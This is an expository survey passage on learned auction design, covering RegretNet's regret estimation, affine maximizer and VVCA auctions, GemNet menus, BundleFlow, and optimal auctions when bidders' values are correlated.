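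RegretNet's original search used 1,000 random starting points and 2,000 steps from each, while RegretFormer's used one starting point and 1,000 steps. ALGnet's used 300 starting points and 300 steps, but its steps were a hundredth of the size of RegretNet's, so many searches stopped before reaching a good misreport. With three bidders and ten items, ALGnet's search found an average gain of 0.0016, although bidders could gain 0.0022 by misreporting their value for a single item. Allowing 2,000 steps instead of 300 tripled the measured regret, and using more starting points made little further difference.

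No single search setting works for every network. For RegretFormer with three bidders and ten items, RegretNet's larger search found a regret of 0.011, while ALGnet's small steps found 0.144. For RegretNet, ALGnet's settings found only a quarter of the regret that RegretNet's own settings found. A thorough search from random starting points is also slow, taking 217 hours for ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, compared with just over one hour for the stronger search.

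Training makes this problem worse because it lowers only the regret that the search finds. It can do this by removing profitable misreports or by changing the network so that the search no longer reaches them. A regret budget doesn't prevent this, because it too applies to the estimate. Ivanov and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when they checked RegretNet with 1,000 search steps instead of the 50 used in training. With three bidders and ten items, the measured regret rose from 0.9 times the stricter budget to 3.7 times.

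EquivariantNet failed in a similar way when Ivanov and colleagues trained each network on ten auction sizes at once. Its average revenue was 2.889, higher than RegretFormer's 2.703, but testing it with misreports taken from the other networks revealed an average regret of 0.0099, two and a half times RegretFormer's.

Even when regret is measured well, the gain over a truthful auction can be small. Selling ten items with uniformly distributed values separately to five bidders, with a reserve of 1/2 on each item, earns 6.72 with no regret. RegretNet earned 6.76 with an average regret of 0.005, and the surcharge example shows that a regret of this size could account for the whole difference.

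### What an average regret leaves out

The penalty, the budget and the published tables all use average regret. An average of 0.001 could mean that every bidder can gain 0.001 by lying, which few would bother to pursue. It could also mean that 99 percent of bidders can gain nothing and the other 1 percent can gain 0.1 each, which is a good reason to lie when values are between 0 and 1.

More training data does not remove this uncertainty, because the generalization bound also concerns averages. A rare profile in which a bidder could gain a lot by misreporting adds little to the loss, so training does little to correct it. The seller cannot ignore such a bidder when calculating revenue, because all the revenue figures assume that everyone reports truthfully. In a DSIC auction, that assumption is safe for every bidder and profile. For a trained network, the seller needs to know the largest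 gains as well as the average, and formal tests for them require a search independent of the one used in training.

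## Exactly truthful networks for several bidders and items

Researchers have built exactly truthful networks for several bidders and items from affine maximizer auctions and from menus. An affine maximizer auction chooses every bidder's items at once with one truthful formula, whose constants are adjusted in training. A menu-based auction gives each bidder a separate menu like RochetNet's, and it is hard to keep two bidders from choosing the same item.

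### Affine maximizer auctions

These auctions extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which chooses the allocation with the highest total value and charges each bidder the loss that their presence causes the others. An *affine maximizer auction* adds a positive weight w_i for each bidder and a *boost* λ(A), positive or negative, for each allocation A. If b_i(A) is the value that bidder i reports for their share of A, the auction chooses the allocation A* with the highest

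Σ_i w_i·b_i(A) + λ(A).

Write S_i(A) for this total without bidder i's own term. Bidder i pays

p_i = (1/w_i)·[max_A S_i(A) − S_i(A*)].

A bidder with true values v_i therefore has the utility

v_i(A*) − p_i = (1/w_i)·[w_i·v_i(A*) + S_i(A*)] − (1/w_i)·max_A S_i(A).

The last term doesn't depend on bidder i's report. The expression in brackets is what the auction maximizes when bidder i tells the truth, so bidder i can't gain by lying. Utility is also never negative. Since v_i(A) is never negative, the maximum with bidder i's term is at least as large as the maximum without it.

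Myerson's auction for one item and two bidders with values uniform on [0,1] and [0,2] is an affine maximizer. Both bidders have weight 1, selling to bidder 1 has a boost of 1/2, and keeping the item has a boost of 1.

In an example with two items, bidder 1 has a weight of 2 and bidder 2 has a weight of 1. Each unsold item adds a boost of 1, and giving both items to the same bidder adds 0.3. Bidder 1 values the items at 0.9 and 0.3, and bidder 2 values them at 1.2 and 1.1.

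| Allocation | Weighted values | Boost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 to bidder 1, item 2 to bidder 2 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Item 1 to bidder 1, item 2 unsold | 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Both items to bidder 1 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Both items to bidder 2 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Both items unsold | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |

The other four allocations total 2.2 or less, so each bidder gets one item. Without bidder 1's values, the best total would be 2.6, and bidder 2's term in the chosen allocation is 1.1. Bidder 1 therefore pays (2.6 − 1.1)/2 = 0.75. Bidder 2 pays 2.8 − 1.8 = 1. The seller earns 1.75, while the plain VCG mechanism would sell both items to bidder 2 for 1.2.

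Bidder 2 in effect faces a menu that offers item 1 for 1.8, item 2 for 1, or both for 2.5. These prices depend only on bidder 1's report and the seller's constants.

### What Roberts's theorem covers

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that every DSIC mechanism is an affine maximizer if at least three outcomes are possible and participants may attach any value, positive or negative, to each outcome. These values may depend on what other participants receive. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson, 2022) points out that ordinary auctions don't meet this condition, because bidders care only about their own items, never object to getting more, and value an empty bundle at zero. With fewer possible values, there are fewer lies to deter, so more auctions are truthful.

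A later theorem by Ron Lavi, Ahuva Mu'alem and Noam Nisan shows that, under some further conditions, a truthful auction must be "almost" an affine maximizer. Duan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design*, cite it as evidence that the class is broad. But the class leaves out some optimal auctions even for a single item. Suppose bidder 1's value is uniform on [0,1], and bidder 2's value is at most v with probability v². Their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 3v/2 − 1/(2v), so when both are positive, bidder 1 should win if

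v_1 > 1/2 + 3v_2/4 − 1/(4v_2).

This boundary is curved, but an affine maximizer compares weighted values plus constants, so the boundary between any two of its allocations is a straight line. The affine maximizer can therefore approximate Myerson's auction here but cannot reproduce it.

### Learning the weights, boosts and allocations

With three bidders and ten items, the seller can allocate the items in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, and each allocation needs a boost. Curry and colleagues instead train a list of 2,048 or 4,096 allocations, which can be lotteries, along with their boosts. As in RochetNet, a softmax replaces the exact maximum during training. With one bidder, the design reduces to a RochetNet menu.

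The trained auctions used very few of these entries. With two bidders, two items and values uniform on [0,1], only 7 to 10 allocations won, and none was a lottery. With three bidders and ten items, about 60 won. The unused entries still mattered for training. When Curry and colleagues kept only the winning entries, reset them to their original starting values and trained again, revenue averaged 0.870 for two bidders and two items. Equally short lists with new random starting values averaged 0.772. Lotteries were useful for a distribution constructed to reward them, where auctions earned 2.06 on average with lotteries and 0.84 without.

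Duan and colleagues introduced AMenuNet, which uses a transformer to generate the list, weights and boosts. The transformer takes as input public descriptions of the bidders and items, or just their identities, but never the bids, so the auction stays truthful. One trained network can also handle auctions of different sizes. With three bidders and ten items, AMenuNet earned 5.59, compared with 5.35 for Curry and colleagues' method. Setting every boost to zero reduced this to 5.41, and replacing the transformer with an ordinary network reduced it to 5.03.

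A *virtual valuations combinatorial auction* (VVCA) reduces the number of boosts by splitting each one among the bidders:

λ(A) = λ_1(A_1) + … + λ_n(A_n),

where A_i is the bundle that bidder i receives. The auction then needs a boost for each bidder and bundle, or 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 boosts for three bidders and ten items. The two-item example above already has this form if each bidder's boost is 0 for nothing, −1 for one item and −1.7 for both, since adding 2 to every total changes nothing.

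In a VVCA, bidder i's "virtual valuation" is w_i·v_i(A_i) + λ_i(A_i), where the seller chooses the constants w_i and λ_i(A_i) by trial and error. Myerson's virtual value comes from the bidder's distribution, need not be linear in the bidder's value, and equals revenue on average. The two give the same ranking in some cases, such as one item with uniform values, but a VVCA's virtual valuations generally don't add up to its revenue.

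Duan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Deterministic Auction Design with Objective Decomposition*, train VVCAs without lotteries. Their algorithm finds the winning allocation exactly by adding one bidder at a time and trying every way to divide each set of items between the new bidder and the earlier ones. This takes about n·3^m steps for n bidders and m items.

Training splits revenue into two parts. One changes continuously with the constants and has an ordinary gradient. The other, the total value of the winning allocation, doesn't change until a different allocation wins, then jumps. Duan and colleagues estimate its slope by adding random noise to the constants and comparing the results. Including the second part raised revenue from 11.81 to 12.55 in a setting with ten items and three bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], [0,2] and [0,3].

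### GemNet's menus

For each bidder, one GemNet network produces the winning probabilities for a menu of options, usually 300, and another sets a price for each option. Both networks take only the rivals' bids as input, so bidders cannot change their own menus and, as in RochetNet, have no reason to lie. Peter Hammond showed in 1979 that every DSIC auction has this form, so a large enough GemNet can approximate auctions that are not affine maximizers.

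However, the bidders' choices may conflict. Suppose two bidders can each buy either item for 0.5 or both for 0.9. Bidder 1, with values 0.8 and 0.7, chooses both. Bidder 2, with values 0.9 and 0.2, chooses item 1, so the seller has promised item 1 twice. Wang and colleagues call menus *compatible* if the bidders' choices never add up to more than one of any item. Reducing both bidders' shares after they choose would break truthfulness. Bidder 1's share would then depend on bidder 2's choice, and bidder 1 can influence that choice because its report affects bidder 2's menu.

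During training, a penalty discourages such conflicts. For each sampled profile and item, the algorithm adds up the probabilities in the bidders' softened choices and penalizes any amount above 1, less a small margin. The loss is

−(average revenue) + λ·(average excess),

and λ grows as training continues. Wang and colleagues then select the network with the highest revenue among those whose rate of conflicts is below 0.1 or 0.5 percent, depending on the problem.

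They remove the remaining conflicts by changing prices. In the example, raising bidder 1's prices to just over 0.6 for item 1 and just over 1.3 for both makes item 2 alone the best choice. But bidder 1 faces the same menu whatever their own values are, so the new prices must work for all of them. The procedure is:

1. Take a grid of possible values and fix bidder 2's values at one grid point.
2. For each of bidder 1's grid values, find which options conflict with bidder 2's choice.
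3. Change bidder 1's prices as little as possible, in total, so that for each of those values some compatible option beats every conflicting one.
4. Repeat for bidder 2's other grid points.

Step 3 is an *integer program*, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those are yes-or-no variables that record which compatible option is best. The program always has a solution, since the seller can raise every price until bidder 1 prefers to buy nothing. With two bidders, adjusting bidder 1's menus is enough. With more, the procedure adjusts the bidders' menus in turn, taking the earlier changes as given.

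For two bidders and two items, a grid of 100 levels per value requires 10,000 programs. Each originally took 2.7 hours on average, for a total of about three years. Wang and colleagues cut this to about an hour by skipping grid points without conflicts, keeping most of the choices that already work, ignoring options too expensive for anyone to want, and using a coarser grid where the menus change slowly. These shortcuts rely on training having already removed nearly all the conflicts.

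### From the grid to every value

Bidders' actual values will usually fall between grid points. There, GemNet computes the menu from the actual bids and applies the price changes from the nearest grid point. To rule out new conflicts, Wang and colleagues use the networks' *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast the outputs can change with the inputs. Let L_a be the constant for the probabilities, L_p the constant for the prices, ε the grid spacing and v_max the highest possible value. Every value is within ε/2 of the nearest grid point, so a probability can differ by at most L_a·ε/2 and a price by at most L_p·ε/2. The integer program requires each bidder's best option to beat every other by at least

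s_m = ε·(1 + L_p + m·L_a·v_max + m·L_a·ε/2).

This margin is meant to be large enough that no bidder changes their choice between grid points. The probabilities in the chosen options may still shift slightly, so the program also leaves n·L_a·ε/2 of each item unassigned. This amount is tiny because Wang and colleagues keep L_a between about 0.00001 and 0.0001. Such a small L_a also means that the options hardly depend on rivals' bids, so the menu adapts to those bids almost entirely through its prices.

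The 1 in s_m covers changes in the bidder's own values, but it is too small for additive bidders with three or more items. If each of three values rises by ε/2, the full bundle gains 1.5ε relative to buying nothing, but the formula allows for only ε, so the bidder could switch to a bundle that conflicts with a rival's choice. Replacing the 1 with m/2 fixes the proof, though the wider margin may require larger price changes. The published margin is large enough for two items and for unit-demand bidders with any number of items.

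### Revenue, run time and size

The table compares revenue for additive bidders whose values are all uniform on [0,1]. The figures come from each method's own paper where possible, and otherwise from the later comparisons by Duan and colleagues.

| Method | 2 bidders, 2 items | 2 bidders, 5 items | 3 bidders, 10 items | 5 bidders, 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson's auction for each item | 0.833 | 2.083 | 5.31 | 6.72 |
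| Lottery affine maximizer | 0.868 | 2.235 | 5.35 | 5.54 |
| AMenuNet | 0.862 | 2.277 | 5.59 | 6.52 |
| Learned VVCA | 0.828 | 2.263 | 5.82 | 6.98 |
| GemNet | 0.878 | 2.31 | not tested | not tested |
| RegretNet (nearly truthful) | 0.878 | 2.34 | 5.54 | 6.76 |

The papers measure computing effort in different ways:

| Method | Time or training steps | Largest auctions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery affine maximizer | 9,000 steps | 30 bidders, 5 items; 5 bidders, 10 items |
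| AMenuNet | Up to 8,000 steps | 30 bidders, 5 items; 5 bidders, 10 items |
| Learned VVCA | Similar time to the two above | 30 bidders, 5 items; 5 bidders, 10 items |
| GemNet | 15 minutes to a few hours of training, plus price changes | 3 bidders, 5 items; 8 bidders, 2 items with two-level values; 2 unit-demand bidders, 10 items |
| RegretNet | Under 13 hours for 5 bidders, 10 items | 5 bidders, 10 items |

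In principle, RegretNet gives up exact truthfulness, affine maximizers cannot represent every truthful auction, and GemNet is hard to scale because its grid grows exponentially with the numbers of bidders and items. The revenue figures only partly support this comparison.

GemNet earns more than affine maximizers in small auctions with several items. With two bidders and two items, its lead over the best lottery affine maximizer is under 1 percent, counting Curry and colleagues' best retrained auction, which earned 0.872. With two unit-demand bidders and ten items, GemNet earned 1.429, 11 percent more than AMenuNet's 1.291. For two bidders and two items, Jiang and colleagues later proved an upper bound on revenue that is within 1.8 percent of what GemNet earned.

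Some of GemNet's published figures need checking. Wang and colleagues give its revenue for two bidders and two items as 0.878 in a table but 0.8979 in the text, and for three bidders and three items as 1.675 in the table but 1.655 in the text. They also report 3.12 for three bidders and five items. Running that auction twice, with five items each time, would earn about 6.25 from ten items, 7 percent more than the learned VVCA's 5.82. In the other uniform auctions with additive bidders, GemNet beat AMenuNet by only 1 to 3 percent.

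In the larger auctions, exact truthfulness does not visibly reduce revenue. With ten items, the learned VVCA earned more than RegretNet, even though it cannot use lotteries and belongs to a narrower class than AMenuNet's auctions, so better training can evidently matter more than a more expressive class.

Several weak results for affine maximizers also come from training, since the class contains better auctions than the networks found:

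- With one buyer and values uniform on [4,16] and [4,7], every menu is an affine maximizer. RochetNet earned 9.779, and AMenuNet earned 9.622.
- With two bidders, two items and values of 3 or 7, where 7 has probability 0.7, the optimal auction charges 7 for each item and earns 12.74. A boost of 7 for each unsold item gives this result if ties favor a sale. GemNet matched it, but AMenuNet earned only 10.29.
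- With two bidders and two items, the learned VVCA earned 0.828, less than a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 on each item. That auction is itself a VVCA and earns 0.833.

Duan and colleagues report the largest gains over item-by-item sale when bidders differ, but their figures for item-by-item sale are too low. For five bidders with values uniform on [0,1] to [0,5] and three items, they give 5.39, less than the VCG mechanism's 6.05. Applying Myerson's formula with each bidder's own virtual values gives 6.89, so the learned VVCA's 7.03 is only 2 percent better. With three such bidders and ten items, item-by-item sale earns 11.37 and the VVCA earns 10 percent more. With thirty such bidders and five items, item-by-item sale earns about 108.4, slightly more than the VVCA's 108.3. The VVCA therefore gains most when few bidders compete for many items, because competition among many bidders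 already keeps prices high.

### Bids on bundles

All these comparisons involve additive or unit-demand bidders. A *combinatorial auction* lets bidders report a separate value for each bundle, as a phone company might if two radio licenses were worth more together than apart. VVCAs can handle such bids with the same formula. In Duan and colleagues' test with three bidders and ten items, random bonuses and penalties made bundles worth more or less than the sum of their items' values. The learned VVCA earned 16.37, compared with 15.63 for the VCG mechanism.

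The number of items is still the main limit, because finding the winners takes about 59,000 steps per bidder for 10 items and 3.5 billion for 20. *Sample Complexity of Automated Mechanism Design* (2016) also proves that, if the distribution can be arbitrary, the number of samples needed to learn a good VVCA for m items grows at least in proportion to 2^m.

Menus have a different problem, because the chance of winning each item no longer determines what an option is worth. An option that gives a buyer a 50% chance of each of two items could deliver both or neither with equal probability, or it could always deliver exactly one. A buyer who needs both items would pay for the first lottery but not the second. Each option therefore has to specify a lottery over bundles, and 50 items have about 10¹⁵ bundles.

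*BundleFlow* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) describes these lotteries for a single buyer using a method from image generation. Each bundle is a corner of an m-dimensional cube, with coordinate 1 for each item it includes and 0 for the rest. The network first learns a *flow*, a rule that moves any starting point to a corner. Each menu option then has a price and, by default, eight weighted starting points, which the flow turns into a lottery over at most eight bundles. Training adjusts the points, weights and prices. Because each lottery has few outcomes, the seller can compute its exact value to the buyer and assign the buyer's best option, which keeps the menu truthful.

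Wang and colleagues tested BundleFlow with up to 150 items on CATS, a standard set of simulated combinatorial auctions. In one 50-item test, it earned 555, while the best of four simpler menus earned 400. With 150 items, it earned 386 and the best simpler menu earned 334. With 10 items, where a menu of 5,000 options can list all 1,024 bundles, BundleFlow earned slightly less than the best simpler menu. Lotteries seem essential to its success, because in another 50-item test, letting each option be a lottery over two bundles instead of a single bundle raised revenue from 279 to 590.

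These gains are worth checking because the published formula multiplies each starting point's weight by a correction for how the flow stretches space. That correction is meant for continuous densities. A single point doesn't need it, since its whole weight moves to the bundle where it lands. If the probabilities in an option no longer add up to 1, the option's computed value will be wrong, and the revenue may be too. No menu can earn more than the buyer's average value for the full set of items, so comparing revenue with that average would be a simple check.

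Extending BundleFlow to several bidders would require GemNet's price changes, and the grid would then need a dimension for every bundle a bidder can value. Wang and colleagues leave this as the main unsolved step. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) handles bids on bundles by accepting approximate truthfulness. Its network balances revenue, efficiency and fairness, and produces auctions that are "fractionally feasible".

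Fractional feasibility limits the total probability of awarding each item to 1, but when bidders want bundles, this may not guarantee that the seller can carry out the allocation. Suppose three bidders each want a different pair from three items, and the auction promises each bidder their pair with probability 1/2. Each item belongs to two pairs, so its total probability is 1, which meets the limit. But any two pairs share an item, so the seller can award only one pair at a time. The three probabilities would therefore have to add up to at most 1, and they add up to 3/2.

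## Auctions for bidders whose values are correlated

Myerson's solution for a single item requires bidders' values to be independent. If they are correlated, a seller who knows the joint distribution can often take the bidders' entire gain by making them bet on each other's reports. If she rules out such bets, she can no longer rely on virtual values to find the best auction, and the problem becomes computationally hard with three or more bidders.

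### Side bets

Myerson gave an example with two bidders who each value the item at 10 or 100. Both values are 100 with probability 1/3, both are 10 with probability 1/3, and otherwise one is 10 and the other 100. The following auction is optimal:

| Values | Probability | Outcome | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 100 | 1/3 | One bidder, chosen at random, buys for 100 | 100 |
| One 100, one 10 | 1/3 | The high bidder buys for 100; the low bidder pays 30 and gets nothing | 130 |
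| Both 10 | 1/3 | One bidder, chosen at random, gets 15; the other gets the item and 5 | −20 |

The seller earns 70 on average. That is also the average of the higher value, so she takes the whole surplus and each bidder expects to gain nothing.

The auction combines a sale at the highest reported value with a side bet. A bidder who reports 10 pays 30 if the rival reports 100 and receives 15 if the rival reports 10. If the bidder's value really is 10, the rival's is 100 with probability 1/3, so the bet breaks even on average. If the bidder's value is actually 100, the rival's is 100 with probability 2/3, so the bet loses 15 on average. This loss cancels the average gain of 15 that a high-value bidder could otherwise get by reporting 10. The gain arises because the rival's value is 10 with probability 1/3, and the liar would then have a half chance of paying 10 for an item worth 100.

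If values were independent, a bidder's beliefs about the rival would not depend on the bidder's own value, so a bet that was fair for an honest bidder would also be fair for one who lied.

It is also an equilibrium, as honesty is, for both bidders always to claim a value of 10, in which case the seller gives the item away and pays out 20 as well. Myerson noted that other optimal auctions for this example avoid this problem. But every optimal auction sometimes pays the bidders. If the seller is not allowed to pay them, her best revenue falls to 66⅔. She then keeps the item when both report 10 and otherwise sells it for 100 to a bidder who reports 100. This simpler auction is DSIC, and no truthful bidder ever loses by taking part.

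### Crémer and McLean's general result

Myerson's auction is only BIC, but a DSIC auction can also earn 70. The seller runs a second-price auction and adds a fee that depends only on the rival's report, so bidders can't change their own fees. In the second-price auction, a bidder with value 100 gains 90 if the rival's value is 10 and nothing otherwise, which averages 30. A bidder with value 10 gains nothing. The seller charges each bidder 60 if the rival reports 100 and pays them 30 if the rival reports 10. This fee averages 30 for a high-value bidder and zero for a low-value one, so both gain nothing on average.

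Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out when such fees exist. Let U_i(v_i) be bidder i's expected gain in the second-price auction. The seller needs a fee c_i(w) for each list w of the rivals' values such that, for every value v_i,

Σ_w Pr(w | v_i)·c_i(w) = U_i(v_i).

There is one equation for each value bidder i might have. The equations have a solution if the lists of probabilities Pr(w | v_i) are linearly independent, meaning that no list is a weighted sum of the others. Almost every distribution with finitely many values meets this condition if the rivals' values can combine in at least as many ways as bidder i has possible values. For BIC auctions, it is enough that no list is a weighted average of the others, which is a weaker condition.

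In *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors*, Papadimitriou and Pierrakos (2010) call independence a "singularity" in this framework, because even a slight correlation lets the seller take everything. But the fees grow as the correlation weakens. Suppose the two values in Myerson's example match with probability 0.51 instead of 2/3. The seller must charge each bidder about 1,125 if the rival reports 100 and pay the bidder about 1,080 if the rival reports 10, even though the item is worth at most 100.

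This makes three assumptions hard to accept:

- *Bidders don't mind risk and can cover any loss.* According to Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, Jacques Robert showed that full extraction fails if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability.
- *Bidders pay after losing.* The auction is individually rational only on average. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos point out that bidders can often cancel their participation once they know the outcome.
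- *The seller knows the bidders' beliefs exactly.* Suppose she sets fees of 60 and −30, but the values match with probability 0.6 instead of 2/3. A bidder with value 10 then expects to lose 6 and stays away. With independent values, an error in the distributions never had this effect.

Heifetz and Neeman (2006) pointed out in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* that a side bet can separate two bidders only if they hold different beliefs about their rivals. If a bidder with value 10 and one with value 100 have read the same market report and hold the same beliefs about their rivals, no side bet can separate them. Heifetz and Neeman considered families of models that include every mixture of their members. If at least one model in such a family has bidders with the same beliefs but different values, full extraction fails for almost every model in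 the family.

In practice, the seller would also have to estimate the joint distribution. *Learning Optimal Auctions with Correlated Valuations from Samples* (2021) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of samples she needs to extract nearly the full surplus.

### Why conditional virtual values are not enough

Researchers who want a practical auction usually require it to be deterministic, DSIC and ex post individually rational. Each bidder then faces a take-it-or-leave-it price that depends only on the rivals' reports w. The derivation of virtual values still works for each w separately and gives

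φ_i(v_i | w) = v_i − (1 − F_i(v_i | w))/f_i(v_i | w).

The seller would like to follow the *greedy rule*, which awards the item to the bidder with the highest conditional virtual value. But a bidder's report now affects the rivals' virtual values too, and raising it can turn a win into a loss. In this example, only three pairs of values are possible:

| Values of bidders 1 and 2 | Probability | Virtual value of bidder 1 | Virtual value of bidder 2 | Greedy winner |
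|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 4 | Bidder 1 |
| 5 and 10 | 0.4 | 5 | 10 | Bidder 2 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.2 | 6 | 7 | Bidder 2 |

When bidder 2 reports 7, the greedy rule lets bidder 1 win with a report of 5 but not with a report of 6. If bidder 1 reports 6, bidder 2's value cannot be 10, so selling to bidder 2 at 7 gives up no chance of a higher price. Bidder 2's virtual value therefore rises from 4 to 7. The greedy rule's average virtual value is 7.2, but no truthful auction earns more than 7, which the seller can get by always selling to bidder 2 at that price.

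Ironing doesn't fix this, because averaging virtual values over an interval is harmless only if the bidder wins at every value in the interval or at none. In the earlier mixture of two uniform distributions, ironing assigns a virtual value of 0.764 to every value from 2.38 to 4.38. Suppose a correlated rival's score falls below 0.764 only when this bidder reports more than 3. The bidder then wins only in the upper part of the interval, where the actual virtual values average about −0.62, so selling there lowers expected revenue.

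### Marginal profit

Papadimitriou and Pierrakos replaced the virtual value with the *marginal profit*. Suppose the seller must charge bidder i at least v. She can still choose any higher price x, so her best revenue from this bidder is the maximum of x·(1 − F_i(x | w)) over all x ≥ v. The marginal profit is the rate at which this maximum grows as v falls, divided by the density:

m_i(v | w) = −(1/f_i(v | w))·d/dv [max_{x ≥ v} x·(1 − F_i(x | w))].

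Their original definition also multiplies this by the joint density, which doesn't change which bidder has the highest marginal profit.

The marginal profit is never negative. For a regular distribution, it is the larger of zero and the virtual value. For the mixture, it is 2v − 4 between 2 and 2.89, zero between 2.89 and 4, and 2v − 8 above 4. If the seller's minimum is between 2.89 and 4, her best price is 4, so lowering the minimum within that range does not increase her profit.

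Using marginal profits assumes that the seller raises each price to the most profitable level at or above the one her allocation rule sets. She can always do this in a deterministic auction, because a higher price cannot make a second bidder win or give anyone a reason to lie. The expected revenue of a truthful deterministic auction therefore cannot exceed the average of the highest marginal profit. The same limit applies to lotteries, since a lottery gives a bidder a random price.

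### Two bidders are easy, three are hard

For two bidders with finitely many values, Papadimitriou and Pierrakos turned the search for the best auction into a graph problem. Each pair of values has two points in the graph, one for a sale to each bidder. The weight of a point is that bidder's marginal profit times the probability of the pair. A line joins two points if no truthful auction can include both sales.

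In the example above, selling to bidder 1 when the values are 5 and 7 has weight 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8. Bidder 1 must then also win at 6 and 7, so this sale conflicts with selling to bidder 2 at 6 and 7, which has weight 1.4, and a line joins the two points. The greedy rule picks both points. The best choice without a conflict has a total weight of 7, which is the highest revenue a truthful auction can earn.

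Every line connects a sale to bidder 1 with a sale to bidder 2, so a network-flow algorithm can find the heaviest conflict-free set in time that grows with the cube of the number of value pairs. If values are continuous and their density is smooth enough, rounding them to a fine enough grid gives an auction as close to optimal as the seller wants.

With three bidders, conflicts can form triangles and this algorithm no longer applies. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos proved that the problem is NP-hard for three or more bidders, even if the seller accepts an auction sufficiently close to the best. No efficient algorithm therefore handles every distribution unless P = NP.

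Finding the best auction is easier if the seller allows lotteries. Shahar Dobzinski, Hu Fu and Robert Kleinberg showed in *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* (2010) that linear programming can then find it in time polynomial in the number of possible value profiles. That number still grows exponentially with the number of bidders. For example, five bidders with 100 possible values each have ten billion profiles. Lotteries can raise the maximum revenue from one item when values are correlated, but not when they are independent.

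Amir Ronen's auction guarantees at least half of the optimal revenue for any number of bidders. It offers the item only to the highest bidder, at the price that maximizes expected revenue given the others' bids and that this bidder's value is at least as high as theirs. No truthful auction can collect more than this from the highest bidder. A truthful auction can collect at most the second-highest value from the other bidders, and Ronen's auction could also have charged the highest bidder that amount. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) notes that the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of bidders. For three bidders, Papadimitriou and Pierrakos raised the guarantee to two thirds.

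### Imitating the greedy rule with a small network

A hardness result for the worst distributions does not rule out a method that does well on ordinary ones. Mingyu Guo, Jiayuan Liu and Vincent Conitzer developed such a method in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*. The 2026 version of the paper extends work they presented in 2024. They train a small network to copy the greedy rule based on marginal profits. The network has too few parameters to reproduce the rule's small violations of monotonicity, so it often learns a monotone version.

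The network takes the n bids, passes them through two layers of 20 units, and produces n + 1 scores, one for each bidder and one for keeping the item. The highest score decides the outcome. During training, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities s_i, and training raises the average of

m_1·s_1 + … + m_n·s_n.

If the final allocation is monotone, each winner's price is the lowest bid that would still have won, or a higher price if that would be more profitable. The method uses no payment network and does not search for misreports.

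To check monotonicity, Guo, Liu and Conitzer use integer programming. Each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. If a yes-or-no variable records which of the two applies, the rest of the network consists of linear equations. For each bidder i and every other outcome j, the solver looks for the largest gap between two bids b and b′ such that:

- bidder i wins with b;
- outcome j occurs with the higher bid b′;
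- all the other bids are the same in both cases.

This takes n² programs. If none finds a gap above zero, the allocation is monotone at every possible bid, including bids absent from the training data. Unlike GemNet's procedure, this check needs no grid.

If the check fails, the solver has found the bids at which monotonicity breaks. The seller can start again with new random parameters or continue training with a penalty at those bids. As a last resort, she can repair the outcome during the auction. She finds the highest bid at which the bidder selected by the network would lose against the same rival bids. She charges at least that amount, and if the bidder offered less, the item stays unsold. Above this price the bidder always wins, so the auction is truthful whatever the network learned.

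### How close the network came

Guo, Liu and Conitzer measured revenue against the marginal-profit ceiling. This is a stricter test than comparing auctions with one another, although part of each gap may exist because no auction can reach the ceiling. They also trained a RegretNet with a small allocation network, discarded its payment network, and used the same integer programs to confirm that the allocation was monotone, which makes the auction strictly truthful.

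| Test | Imitation network | Strictly truthful RegretNet | Uniform price with the best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 17 distributions | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 bidders, 10 distributions | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 4 bidders, 10 distributions | 0.78% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| 5 bidders, 10 distributions | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 2 units, 3 to 5 bidders | 0.67% | not tested | 5.1% |
| Real bid data, 2 bidders | 2.0% | not tested | 22% |

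Each figure is the average shortfall from the ceiling. The last column shows results for a second-price auction when there is one item and a third-price auction when there are two units. Most of the distributions are random grids with constant density within each cell.

For two bidders, Guo, Liu and Conitzer also rounded bids to multiples of 0.01 and solved for the best auction directly. This took seconds, and the resulting auction's revenue averaged about 0.14 percent below the ceiling, so the network isn't needed in this case. It becomes useful with three or more bidders, because the direct method is then too slow.

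The comparison with RegretNet gives the imitation network an advantage. RegretNet learned from samples alone, while the imitation network needs the exact joint distribution to compute marginal profits. RegretNet's networks were also larger, but they were trained for the same number of steps and with little tuning.

Training produced a monotone allocation on the first attempt for nearly all the two-bidder distributions, and in at least six of ten attempts for three to five bidders. A run took a few minutes on one processor core when no repair was needed. With repairs it took up to six hours, because estimating revenue meant solving integer programs for 10,000 simulated auctions. Running a single auction is almost instant. Checking the larger RegretNet allocations for five bidders took 21 to 100 minutes each.

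Guo, Liu and Conitzer looked for harder cases by searching for distributions on which the greedy rule greatly overstates the achievable revenue. They trained 100 networks on each of two such distributions. The best network that was monotone without repair earned 0.435 on the first and 0.452 on the second, while the best repaired network earned 0.444 and 0.463. Some of this improvement may be luck, since picking the best of many runs favors overestimates and the repaired figures have standard errors of 0.003.

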